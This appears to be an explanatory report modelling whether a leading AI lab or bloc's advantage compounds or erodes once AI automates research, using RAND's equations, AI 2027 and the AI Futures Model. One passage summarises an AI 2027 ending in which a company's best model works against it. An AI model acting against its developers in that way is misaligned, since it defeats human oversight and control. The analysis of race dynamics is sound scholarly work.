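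These lags all come from a period when people still did much of the research, and they cover only released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader holds each model back for two months and the follower releases its own immediately, the true lag is two months longer than the measured one. If the leader holds models back for longer as they become more useful for research, the true lag can grow while the measured one stays the same.

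Even a perfectly measured lag would be consistent with both broad expectations about leads, because a follower can keep a steady lag either by learning from the leader or by having similar chips. Epoch AI expects that leading labs may widen the capability gap, because they can run more copies of the best models to do research.

The difference would show once the leader's pace changed for long enough. Suppose the lag is four months and the frontier moves at two index points a month, then speeds up to four:

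| After the frontier's pace doubles | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage speeds up as much as research | 2 months | 8 points |
| Leakage continues at the same monthly rate, or equal labs share nothing | 4 months | 16 points |
| The leader's research speeds up in ways the follower can't match | more than 4 months | more than 16 points |

The middle row could reflect followers relying on the leader's models and published methods, or followers doing all their own research. If the leader stopped selling its models and publishing its methods, only followers that relied on them would slow down, which would help show which explanation is right.

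The frontier has sped up since October 2025, by an estimated 1.4-fold pooled across several developers, but that is not enough for this test. Epoch AI's earlier averages were a lag of three months and a gap of seven points. A 1.4-fold acceleration should either shorten that lag to about two months or widen that gap to about ten points. In early 2026, the lag was four months and the gap was eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Later figures suggest that followers were gaining. Mozilla reports a gap of five points on September 1, and Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. All these changes are small compared with the effect of a single release or a stricter definition of catching up.

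Mozilla also finds that the task horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, which would be strong evidence against compounding. But such extrapolations have a poor record. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, the lag Raschka measured was 93 days.

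## RAND's model of two competing blocs

Past lags cannot show whether a lead will erode or compound once AI does the research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) works out the conditions for each outcome. It models the income gap between two rival blocs of countries, one leading and one trailing, so its numbers do not apply directly to AI labs. The general form of its equation for the technology gap does apply, as do two kinds of feedback that most lab models leave out: a leader may learn from the wide use of its AI, and it may spend its extra income on chips.

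RAND's February 2026 report introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" for a state of competition in which feedback makes an early lead grow until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. Even a small lead qualifies if it feeds itself, because the term describes how a gap changes over time rather than how large it is. The term is also narrower than Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", because a much richer bloc may still be unable to force others to do anything.

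### Three gaps that add up to an income gap

In the model, each bloc produces goods with capital, people and AI. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace people in every job. A bloc's income then depends on the quality of its technology, how much AI labour its economy actually uses, and its capital.

All gaps are differences in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. If X is the technology gap, Z the deployment gap and Y the income gap, then:

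Y = 0.3 · (capital gap) + 0.7 · (X + Z)

Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and its use of AI gives it 1.5 times as much effective labour per person. With equal capital, its income per person is 2.2 times the follower's. Higher productivity also attracts investment, and once capital has caught up, the ratio is 3. In the "fast" version of the model, capital catches up at once, so Y = X + Z. In the "slow" version, this takes years.

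Three equations describe how the gaps change, with H for the gap in hardware, such as chips and data centres:

dX/dt = a_X · X + ℓ · min(Z, H)

dZ/dt = a_Z · Z + u · X − q · max(Z − H, 0)

dH/dt = a_H · H + w · Y

The letters differ from the original ones, because λ, β and τ already have other meanings here. Time is in years.

| Coefficient | Original symbol | What it measures | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|---|
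| a_X | λx | How a technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| ℓ | β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| a_Z | λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| u | ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| q | τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| a_H | λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
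| w | μ | How much higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A negative a_X means the follower copies technology faster than the leader can build on its lead. At −0.14, copying alone would halve the gap in about five years. A positive a_X means better AI helps build better AI enough to outweigh the copying.

The terms with min and max describe a hardware shortage. A bloc learns only from AI it has the chips to run, so when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, learning depends only on the hardware gap. The shortage also pulls the deployment gap back towards the hardware gap.

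Each equation also includes a term for the leader's head start. This term makes the gap grow at a fixed rate for a few months and then fades. Whether the gap lasts after that depends on the coefficients in the table.

### When a small gap grows

The simplest case is one with plenty of hardware and fast capital. The hardware equation then has no effect on the other two, which become:

dX/dt = a_X · X + ℓ · Z

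dZ/dt = u · X + a_Z · Z

Suppose both gaps settle into growing at the same rate, n. Replacing dX/dt with n·X and dZ/dt with n·Z, and then eliminating X and Z, gives:

(n − a_X) · (n − a_Z) = ℓ · u

The larger solution is the rate that eventually takes over:

n = ½ · [a_X + a_Z + √((a_X − a_Z)² + 4ℓu)]

If n is negative, both gaps close. This requires a_X + a_Z to be below zero and a_X · a_Z to be larger than ℓ · u.

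One route to divergence is therefore a positive a_X, which Sytsma compares to an intelligence explosion. Because a_Z is always negative in the model, the product a_X · a_Z is then negative and can never exceed ℓ · u, so the gap grows no matter how fast deployment spreads.

The gap can also grow when both a_X and a_Z are negative, through a loop that the report calls the development flywheel. The leader uses more AI, learns from using it, improves its technology and can then use still more. If both gaps would shrink at 20% a year on their own, the loop makes them grow once ℓ · u exceeds 0.04, for example when ℓ and u are both just above 0.2. This resembles older economic models of learning by doing, except that here learning must be faster than diffusion for the gap to grow.

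If hardware is scarce, the leader cannot expand its use of AI beyond what its chips allow, and the flywheel stalls. A third route can then open. The leader earns more, spends some of the money on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more again. With fast capital, the income gap in this case is X + H, and the two equations that matter are:

dX/dt = a_X · X + ℓ · H

dH/dt = w · X + (a_H + w) · H

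They have the same form as before, so when a_X is negative, the gap grows if ℓ · w is larger than a_X · (a_H + w). This condition is harder to meet when hardware is scarce. For example, suppose the technology gap fades at 15% a year, the deployment and hardware gaps fade at 20%, u is 0.5 and w is 0.05. The gap then grows if ℓ is above 0.06 when hardware is plentiful, but ℓ has to be above 0.45 when it is scarce.

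Slow capital adjustment delays all of this but does not prevent it. The capital gap moves towards the income gap at a rate set by depreciation, which is 7% to 12% a year in the model. At 10%, it takes about ten years to get halfway. Meanwhile, if hardware is plentiful, technology and deployment keep diverging exactly as before.

### A flywheel that runs into a shortage of chips

Before the main simulations, Sytsma works through several archetypes with fixed coefficients. One shows that a lead can compound even though every gap would quickly fade by itself. In this archetype, all three self-feedbacks are −0.2, ℓ and u are both 0.9, q is 0.5, w is 0.1, and AI labour is no more productive than human labour. The leader's head start adds 0.5 a year to each gap for six months.

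Without a hardware limit, n would be −0.2 + 0.9, or 0.7 a year, so the log gaps would double every year. The leader would be 100 times as rich as the follower after about three and a half years. But better technology raises the demand for AI faster than the leader can build hardware, so the hardware shortage begins almost immediately. The hardware equations then give an n of only 0.15 a year.

If the head start ends abruptly after six months, these equations give an income ratio of 1.7 at that point, 3.9 after five years and 19 after ten. The ratio passes 100 in about year 13 and reaches roughly a million in year 20. It grows this steeply because, in these equations, its logarithm grows exponentially.

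In the intelligence-explosion archetype, a_X is 0.1 and the loop between deployment and learning is weak, but strong reinvestment in hardware keeps chips plentiful. The archetype's n is about 0.14, so it diverges at nearly the same pace as the flywheel. The stable-gap archetype has moderate values throughout, and its coefficients imply that the lead halves only about every 32 years. It counts as convergent, but the lead would shrink by only about a third over the 20 years of the simulation.

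### What the simulations found

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times, drawing every coefficient independently at random from its range for each 20-year run. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital was either fast or slow, giving eight combinations with 500 runs each. At its strongest and longest, the head start alone could make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

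The main measure of severity is a 100-fold income gap by year 20. If the two economies start equal, the leader's has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that gap. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual output.

| Head start | Converge, fast capital | Reach 100-fold, fast capital | Converge, slow capital | Reach 100-fold, slow capital |
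|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

On average, 21% of the runs converge and 51% reach a 100-fold gap. The remaining 28% count as divergent, but the gap grows so slowly that after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but barely changes how many runs converge. Something close to this follows from the equations alone, because the conditions for convergence depend on the coefficients and not on the size of the lead. The share of runs that converge varies between 20% and 24%, and with 500 runs in each group, chance alone could explain most of that variation. Shortening the leader's head start therefore gives a follower more time but doesn't change whether the gap is growing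 or shrinking.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive a_X. Reinvestment in hardware produced the gap in 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone produced it in two. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap alone because it usually runs into a hardware shortage, as in the archetype. Sytsma's blog post of the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with a positive a_X and 14.5 years without. The fastest runs took about three years.

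### Can the follower stop it?

To test whether a follower could still respond, Sytsma took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and changed some coefficients from the moment the leader became five times as rich as the follower. The changes represent two policy packages. "Full-stack denial" combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures against the leader's supply chains and data centre construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and procurement rules to limit how widely third countries adopt the leader's AI.

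If a_X is negative, the strong version of full-stack denial prevents a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs, and strong containment prevents one in 19%. If a_X is positive, the same version of full-stack denial prevents the gap in only 12% of the runs, and strong containment in less than 1%.

The result against a positive a_X is weak partly because the intervention is small. Strong denial lowers a_X by 0.06, so it turns a positive a_X negative only if the starting value is below 0.06, which covers about an eighth of the positive range. A policy that slowed the leader's AI research more would do better in the model. Sytsma does not estimate how much any real policy would change a_X.

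The report concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When a_X is positive, strong denial works in about a quarter of the runs if it starts early, and its success rate falls quickly as the gap widens. The evidence for this is more mixed when a_X is negative. At a fivefold gap, tripling the strength of full-stack denial raises its success rate from 30% to 93%, and the strong version works almost equally well across a range of early starting points.

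### How much the sampled range decides

The range for a_X is −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of it lies above zero. Every run with a positive a_X diverges, whatever the other coefficients are. The choice of range therefore makes about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs diverge, and no more than 37.5% could be expected to converge.

We estimate from the published counts that about 78% of the runs with a positive a_X reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative one. If only a fifth of the draws had been positive and nothing else had changed, about 20% of all runs would have reached a 100-fold gap instead of 51%. The blog post presents the simulation results as evidence that "Decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". But the simulations support this only if a positive a_X is itself unexceptional, which is disputed.

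Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that a positive a_X automatically produces divergence, and attributes the shares to the sampled ranges as well as to the model. Sytsma chose wide ranges because nobody knows the true values, and does not claim that intelligence explosions are likely or that dominance is inevitable. The shares are best read as showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The split between 78% and 5% is more informative than the overall figure of about half, because it depends much less on how often a_X is positive.

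### A growth rate used as a feedback coefficient

Sytsma calculates the upper end of the range from Forethought's estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this growth four times as fast, which gives the leader an extra 3 × 1.4, or 4.2, a year. Half of software progress counts towards technology quality, and a quarter of the speedup remains after the follower copies the leader. The result is 4.2 × 1/2 × 1/4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

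The result, 0.53 a year, is how much faster the leader's technology improves than the follower's. But a_X is a coefficient that the model multiplies by the existing gap. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers per year, but they lead to very different paths for the gap.

Suppose the leader begins with technology 10% better than the follower's, a log gap of about 0.1. If the gap grows by a constant 0.5 a year, it reaches about 5.1 after ten years, and the leader's technology is about 160 times as good as the follower's. If a_X is 0.5 instead, the gap at first grows by less than 0.05 a year because it is small. But after ten years the leader's technology is more than a million times as good, and after 20 years the ratio has over 900 digits. The model represents a constant difference in growth with the head-start term, which lasts at most two years.

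The research equation gives the coefficient a_X more directly. For a small gap without leakage, a_X equals the leader's growth rate times λ − β, the strength of the feedback from better software to faster research. With Sytsma's fourfold speedup, the growth rate is 5.6 a year. If r is 1.2, a_X is 0.28 when λ is 0.3 and 0.93 when λ is 1. If r is 0.7 and λ is 1, a_X is −2.4. An upper bound of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable size if r is above 1, but the sign of a_X depends on r, which Sytsma's calculation does not include.

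The other inputs are also imprecise. Forethought gives only a rough figure for software progress after full automation, a doubling every month or two, which is three to six times the present rate. With that range, the same calculation gives upper bounds of 0.35 to 0.88.

Sytsma supports the assumption that half of software progress counts with a finding that algorithms account for 40–60% of frontier AI improvements, which Sytsma credits to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The share depends on whether algorithmic gains are compared with Moore's law or with the growth in training compute. Over the seven years in which Hernandez and Brown found the 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition, Moore's law gave an 11-fold gain, so the algorithms' share was about 60% on a log scale. But the compute in the largest training runs grew far faster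 than Moore's law because developers also spent more. It rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while effective compute, which includes better algorithms, rose an estimated 7.5-million-fold, making the algorithms' share only about a fifth. Using a fifth instead of a half would lower the upper bound to 0.21, and about 41% of the range would be positive instead of 62.5%.

Sytsma describes the calculation as a simple way to capture an advantage with no historical precedent. The lack of precedent is a fair reason to allow positive values, but it does not make them more likely than negative ones.

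The range for w has a similar problem, probably in the other direction. Sytsma sets it to match spending of 0.3% to 10% of a bloc's output on AI infrastructure, from roughly today's level to a wartime mobilisation. But w measures how strongly an income gap speeds up the growth of a hardware gap. If both blocs spend the same share of income on hardware, w equals each year's new hardware divided by the existing stock. If that stock more than tripled every year, as the labs' stock of chips recently has, w would be above 1.

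In the earlier example, the threshold for ℓ falls from 0.45 to about 0.02 if w rises from 0.05 to 1.2 while the hardware gap's net self-feedback (a_H + w) stays at −0.15. A stock of chips can't triple every year for 20 years, but the simulations may still understate how often reinvestment in hardware makes a lead compound.

### Diffusion when the gap is wide

All the equations are linear, so diffusion removes the same share of a gap whether the leader is 10% or 1,000 times ahead. Sytsma acknowledges that a follower far behind may have more to gain from copying, and more finished examples to copy. If diffusion became stronger as the gap widened, fewer situations would lead to divergence, and where the gap grows forever in the linear model, it would instead settle at "a very large, but finite, gap".

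The gap between the blocs need not become very large. Suppose technology reinforces itself at a rate of 0.3 a year and diffusion closes the gap at 0.1 a year, so that a_X is 0.2. In the linear model, the log gap doubles every three and a half years indefinitely. If diffusion is instead proportional to the gap in levels, as in Nelson and Phelps's model, a small gap grows at the same rate at first but stops growing when the leader's technology is about 6.7 times as good as the follower's. If the first rate is 0.6, which puts a_X at the top of the range, the limit is about 18.5 times. Both limits leave out the gains from deployment, which would raise them.

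Diffusion could also weaken as the gap grows, as in the logistic form that Benhabib and Spiegel favoured. A commenter on Forethought's essay about countries outgrowing the world expects something like this during an intelligence explosion, because AI workers would leak less than people and the side with better AI would be harder to hack. If so, the linear form makes catching up look too easy.

The model also leaves out trade, apart from flows of capital. Forethought argues that economies that trade with each other should count as one unit. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the others traded among themselves, so a country or bloc would need more than half. Competing AI companies in the leading country would also want to sell their AI's labour to foreign firms, because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. Much of the new technology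 would then be built outside the leading country, where it would be hard to keep secret. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably still outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading.

Sytsma lists further limits. The model has no alliances or third parties, and it assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. Its assumption that AI can perfectly replace human labour matters less. If people remain partly irreplaceable, a decisive advantage is still possible, but differences in deployment may take longer to show up as differences in income.

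### Applying the model to two labs

If X is the gap in log software level between two labs and H is the gap in chips, the technology equation has the same form as the two-lab model with leakage, where a small gap grows at the rate c·g − δ. The main difference is that Sytsma keeps this rate constant for 20 years, while in the lab model it changes as research accelerates.

In the running example, with r at 1.2 and λ at 1, the better researchers at the leading lab would widen the gap by about 0.7 a year at first, while diffusion at Gan's rate would narrow it by about 1.3 a year. The equivalent of a_X therefore starts at about −0.6, well below RAND's lowest value of −0.30. It turns positive about eight months after the leader automates and then keeps rising. A single constant can't represent both phases. RAND's range is also too narrow for labs that copy each other within months, because it is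 based partly on how slowly knowledge from ordinary research becomes obsolete.

The hardware loop transfers more easily, because it resembles the loop from revenue to compute that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Forethought suggests that a company with a temporary software lead might buy up the vast majority of AI compute, because better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip than its rivals could. The follower would then be short of chips even after it had learned the leader's methods. But the loop's speed depends on how quickly a lab can turn revenue into working data centres. Sytsma's figures for building a data centre range from 1.25 to 5.5 years, longer than most measured lags between labs.

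## Takeoff simulations with a leading and a trailing developer

RAND's simulations calculate what happens to both sides of a race, while the best-known simulations of AI takeoff calculate a path only for the leader. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing people. Where these takeoff simulations include a follower, the authors chose its position by judgement.

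### Davidson's compute-centred model

Davidson published an early model of this kind in January 2023. It ranks AI systems by the effective compute used to train them. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, about three years pass in the model between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson expected superintelligence 1 to 12 months later.

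Two feedback loops drive the acceleration. Impressive demonstrations attract investors, who pay for larger training runs, and AI does a growing share of the research on software and chips. The model limits the second loop with a bottleneck parameter, which Davidson sets to the equivalent of an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. At that value, work that AI cannot do, or that needs physical equipment, limits how much AI can speed up research.

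The model tracks the largest AI system in each year and has no second developer. Delaying its path by a few months would not reliably simulate a follower, because investment depends on the calendar date. Once investors decide that AI is important, they will probably give money to several labs, including those that are behind.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. Newer data moves the median date for human-level AI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson does not claim that his model describes progress after full automation well, and a small lead might become a large one during that period.

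### The leader's path in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to keep up. They wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and used separate forecasts to guide its numbers.

The scenario measures AI's contribution with a "progress multiplier", its term for the research speedup. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments, but leaves out the effect of extra chips. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September.

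Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) modelled the later part of this path in *Takeoff Forecast*. For each of several milestones, they estimated the multiplier and how long human researchers with a fixed stock of chips would take to reach the next milestone.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date in the model | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder | 5 | 4 years, or none (15% chance) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
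| AI matches the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| AI is far better than any human AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| AI is far better than any human at everything | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

At each milestone, the AI is also much faster than a person and cheap enough to run in large numbers. The model then divides the human-only time by a multiplier that rises along the way. If the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂ by a constant percentage for each year of human-only work, H years of that work take:

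H · (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the step from 25 to 250, this turns 19 years into 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

The inputs are mostly judgements, and the results are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the last milestone runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The model also includes only one lab, so DeepCent's position does not come from it.

### DeepCent's lag

DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They thought DeepSeek was further behind than this suggested, because OpenAI had probably had a similar model internally for some time.

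In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, which nearly closes the gap. By August, DeepCent is two months behind again, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. The multipliers are consistent with a two-month lag, because OpenBrain's was 10 in June. If OpenBrain keeps racing, DeepCent is three months behind in November.

We can use the multipliers to estimate how long human researchers alone would take to make the progress that separates the two companies:

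| Date in the scenario | DeepCent's lag | The same distance in human-only research |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | about 9 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | about 2.5 years |
| November 2027 | 3 months | about 19 years |

Between mid-2026 and November 2027, the lag halves while the distance in human-only research grows about 25-fold.

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose these lags without a formula, but the two-lab model gives similar ones. In the scenario, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute after the theft. If the theft cut the lag to zero and research speed rises with the square root of compute, DeepCent would be 1.8 months behind in August and 2.6 months behind in November.

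The scenario also has DeepCent progressing at half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has less compute. The lag itself probably slows DeepCent about as much. The AI Futures Project later reported that the takeoff forecast used an r of 1.56 for some steps and 2.77 for others. With those values, a follower with a multiplier of 10 and as many chips as OpenBrain would progress at 56–72% of OpenBrain's pace. Halving its chips would lower this to 39–51%.

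OpenBrain's American rivals steal nothing from it and do not catch up. They start three to nine months behind, and in July 2027 they release models that approach the one OpenBrain had in January. They are still about six months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier has more than tripled since January. The scenario does not give multipliers for these rivals.

In an alternative ending, OpenBrain finds that its best model is working against it and goes back to a weaker but more transparent design. OpenBrain's multiplier falls from 70 to 20, and DeepCent catches up by December. The US government then arranges for OpenBrain to take over most of its American rivals' compute, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for DeepCent.

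By February 2028, the multipliers are 200 for OpenBrain and 150 for DeepCent. OpenBrain's had risen tenfold in three or four months, so its lead is only about two weeks. With five times the compute and a square-root return on it, OpenBrain should have gained more than a month since December, even without the American cyberattacks that slow DeepCent in the scenario. This ending therefore seems to give compute less weight than the racing ending does.

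### What has changed since AI 2027

The compute shares have a firmer basis than the lags. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, modelled how many AI chips the world would produce, who would own them and how the owners would use them. The scenario gives OpenBrain chips equivalent to 2.5 million Nvidia H100s in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of that year, or about 11% of the 16 million in operation worldwide (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). OpenAI would have to nearly double its share to match the 20% that OpenBrain has in August 2027.

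The scenario's six-month Chinese lag has held up fairly well, since Epoch AI measured a four-month lag for open-weight models in early 2026. But the scenario also expected China to be merging its AI companies into a single project by August 2026, and no such merger was visible by then.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo no longer expected any one company to be as far ahead as OpenBrain, but still expected roughly the same sequence of events, perhaps a year or two later.

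### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecasts with a single model of the leading AI project, from today's systems to superintelligence. The model has three stages:

- In the first stage, AI takes over coding. It ends with an "Automated Coder", which can replace a project's entire coding staff. The original version estimates when this happens by extending METR's trend in task horizons, and the 2026 version can also use trends in coding speedups or company revenue.
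- In the second stage, AI takes over research taste. It ends when AI matches the project's best researcher.
- In the third stage, people no longer contribute, and AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Faster coding lets a project set up more experiments, but the project soon runs short of compute to run them, so further coding improvements matter less and less. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, which is why a very fast takeoff usually depends on it.

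The AI Futures Project checks whether taste alone could sustain an acceleration after full automation. It uses the ratio b, which is the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. This ratio is below 1 when r is above 1.

The AI 2027 forecast used a b between 0.64 and 0.78. With the new model's median inputs, b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. With λ at 1, that is equivalent to an r of about 0.79. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the AI 2027 forecast.

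These figures use Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's, which Jaffe and Sherburn combined with the TasteVal trend, are more favourable to acceleration.

Takeoff can be fast even when taste alone is not enough, because the model also includes new chips and better coding. With Lifland's settings, the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is under a year in 26% of simulations and under three years in 43%. Lifland raises these chances to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing and labs might shift to research that needs less compute.

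The project has since moved its forecasts earlier. In its April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was earlier than the previous median of late 2029. By August, the team's medians ranged from 2027 to 2030. The August version of the model includes the time needed to train a new AI model, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

The AI Futures Model does not include a rival lab. One could run it again with a rival's chips and staff, but that would assume the follower learns nothing from the leader. If coding adds little by the time of full automation, the median r of 0.79 implies that the gap between two equally equipped labs would then narrow, even as growing stocks of chips speed up both.

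The model is also complicated, with 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight. Even without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035 in most of its simulations. If these gains came at a constant exponential rate over nine years, a lab with a three-month lead would have software only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the trailing lab's. The gap would be large only if much of the improvement happened within a few months.

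### Where the figures for China's lag come from

Gan's two-country model uses three figures from a post that the AI Futures Project published on August 5, 2026. In the post, the project proposes ways for the United States to slow its own AI development and answers the objection that China would then win.

The first figure is the American lead of four to eight months. The post calls this the "raw capabilities lead" and presents it as an impression, without a calculation. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports for open-weight models is at the lower end of this range.

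The second is a catch-up time of about a year if the United States stopped. This is twice the six-month lag because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Without new American models to learn from, Chinese labs would take twice as long as the United States did to cover the same ground.

A shortage of chips could justify nearly the same number. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, doubles it every six months and learns nothing more from the leader. With a square-root return to compute, it would need 9 months to close a four-month lag, 11 for a six-month lag and 13 for an eight-month lag. The explanation matters for policy because restricting China's access to American models would slow it while the race continues if it depends on them, but would do less if it is mainly short of chips.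 In that case, more chips would shorten the time it needs to catch up.

The third figure, 18 months from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top human experts at almost everything, is an assumption made "for the sake of example", not a forecast or an output of the AI Futures Model. In the post's hypothetical, outside experts estimate that a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months, and the post then calculates how much risk regulators could allow each company per month. This takeoff is faster than under Lifland's December 2025 settings, which led most simulations to take more than three years to reach superintelligence, although superintelligence is a more demanding endpoint.

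The post uses the AI Futures Model to project how its proposed rules would slow the leader. It estimates China's response separately, so China's projected progress does not change when American progress slows. Yet according to the post, slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

It also suggests that the United States could end up with a larger lead by slowing down. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they improved their security first, they might reach superhuman AI later but keep it to themselves for longer.

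### Why the same leader can have different gaps

The table compares these simulations with those of Gan and RAND, which calculate the gap.

| Simulation | Returns | Follower's speed | Diffusion | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Usually enough for an explosion | No follower | None | None |
| *AI 2027* | r of 1.56 to 2.77 | Chosen by the authors: half the leader's in August 2027 | Chosen by the authors: stolen weights and secrets | Chosen by the authors: 6 months, then 2, then 3 |
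| AI Futures Model | r of about 0.79 from taste alone (median) | No follower | None | None |
| AI Futures Project's 2026 example | Not stated; takeoff assumed to take 18 months | About half the leader's, if the leader stops | Important, but without a number | Estimated: 4–8 months, with a year to catch up |
| Gan | Research speed rises tenfold between two milestones | 13% of the leader's at the same capability and date | 10.6% of the gap each month | Calculated: catch-up time of 12 months, and never below 9.9 if both race |
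| RAND | Self-feedback of the technology gap from −0.30 to 0.50 a year | Not separate; the model tracks only gaps | Included in the self-feedback | Calculated: 100-fold income gap in 51% of runs |

Two simulations can produce the same path of progress for the leader but different gaps between the leader and the follower. The gap depends partly on why the leader speeds up and how much of the cause also helps the follower, and the leader's path alone doesn't show either.

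In the running example, the leader's own better models cause all of the acceleration. An equally equipped follower therefore stays three months behind, and after a year the leader's software is 15 times as good as the follower's.

Suppose instead that r is exactly 1 and the acceleration comes from something that grows at both labs on the same dates, such as their stocks of chips. We can choose the growth so that the leader's path is unchanged, month by month. But the follower now speeds up at the same time as the leader instead of three months later. The ratio stays at 3.1, its value when the follower automated, and the lag falls to 1.1 months.

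The AI 2027 forecast is closer to the first case because it assumes a fixed amount of training compute and an r well above 1. The AI Futures Model with median settings is closer to the shared-growth case because taste alone cannot sustain the acceleration, and new chips make up some of the shortfall. If each model included an identical follower and the inputs were adjusted so that the leaders' paths matched, the gap would widen in AI 2027 and could stay the same or narrow in the AI Futures Model.

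## Learning by doing: models in which experience protects the leader

In the takeoff simulations, a lab speeds up because its AI models get better at research or because it gets more chips. An older group of economic models uses a simpler mechanism called learning by doing, in which producers get better at making something by making more of it. If the better producer also gets more of the orders, it can keep a small early lead, even though its product does no research.

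The usual learning curve is a power law. If K is experience, counted in units made so far, then productivity A (output per unit of labour or other inputs) is proportional to:

K^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) is the number of times productivity doubles when experience doubles. If the cost per unit falls by 20% each time experience doubles, ε is about 0.32.

On this curve, a head start loses value over time if both producers work at the same rate. Suppose the leader has made 100 units and the follower 60, so the leader is 18% more productive. After each has made another 1,000 units, the leader is only 1% more productive. Experience therefore protects the leader only if the leader gets more of the later work than the follower.

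### Krugman's model of specialisation

Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, models two countries that can each make many different goods. Firms learn from all earlier production of the same good in their own country, and to a lesser extent from production abroad. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts of one good that the two countries have made so far, their experience is:

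K₁ = Q₁ + φ · Q₂

K₂ = Q₂ + φ · Q₁

The spillover share φ (phi) is how much a country learns from a unit made abroad, compared with a unit made at home. It is 0 if nothing spills over and 1 if both countries learn equally from every unit.

Whichever country can make a good more cheaply, given its wages, makes all of it. Suppose one country can initially make shoes slightly more cheaply than the other. Every pair it makes adds a full unit to its own experience but only a fraction φ of a unit to the other country's, so its cost advantage in shoes usually grows. The other country gains an advantage in the goods it makes in the same way. Consumers spend a fixed share of their income on each good, so relative wages stay constant as long as each country keeps making the same goods. Neither country has a reason to switch, so the early pattern of specialisation persists even if it arose by chance.

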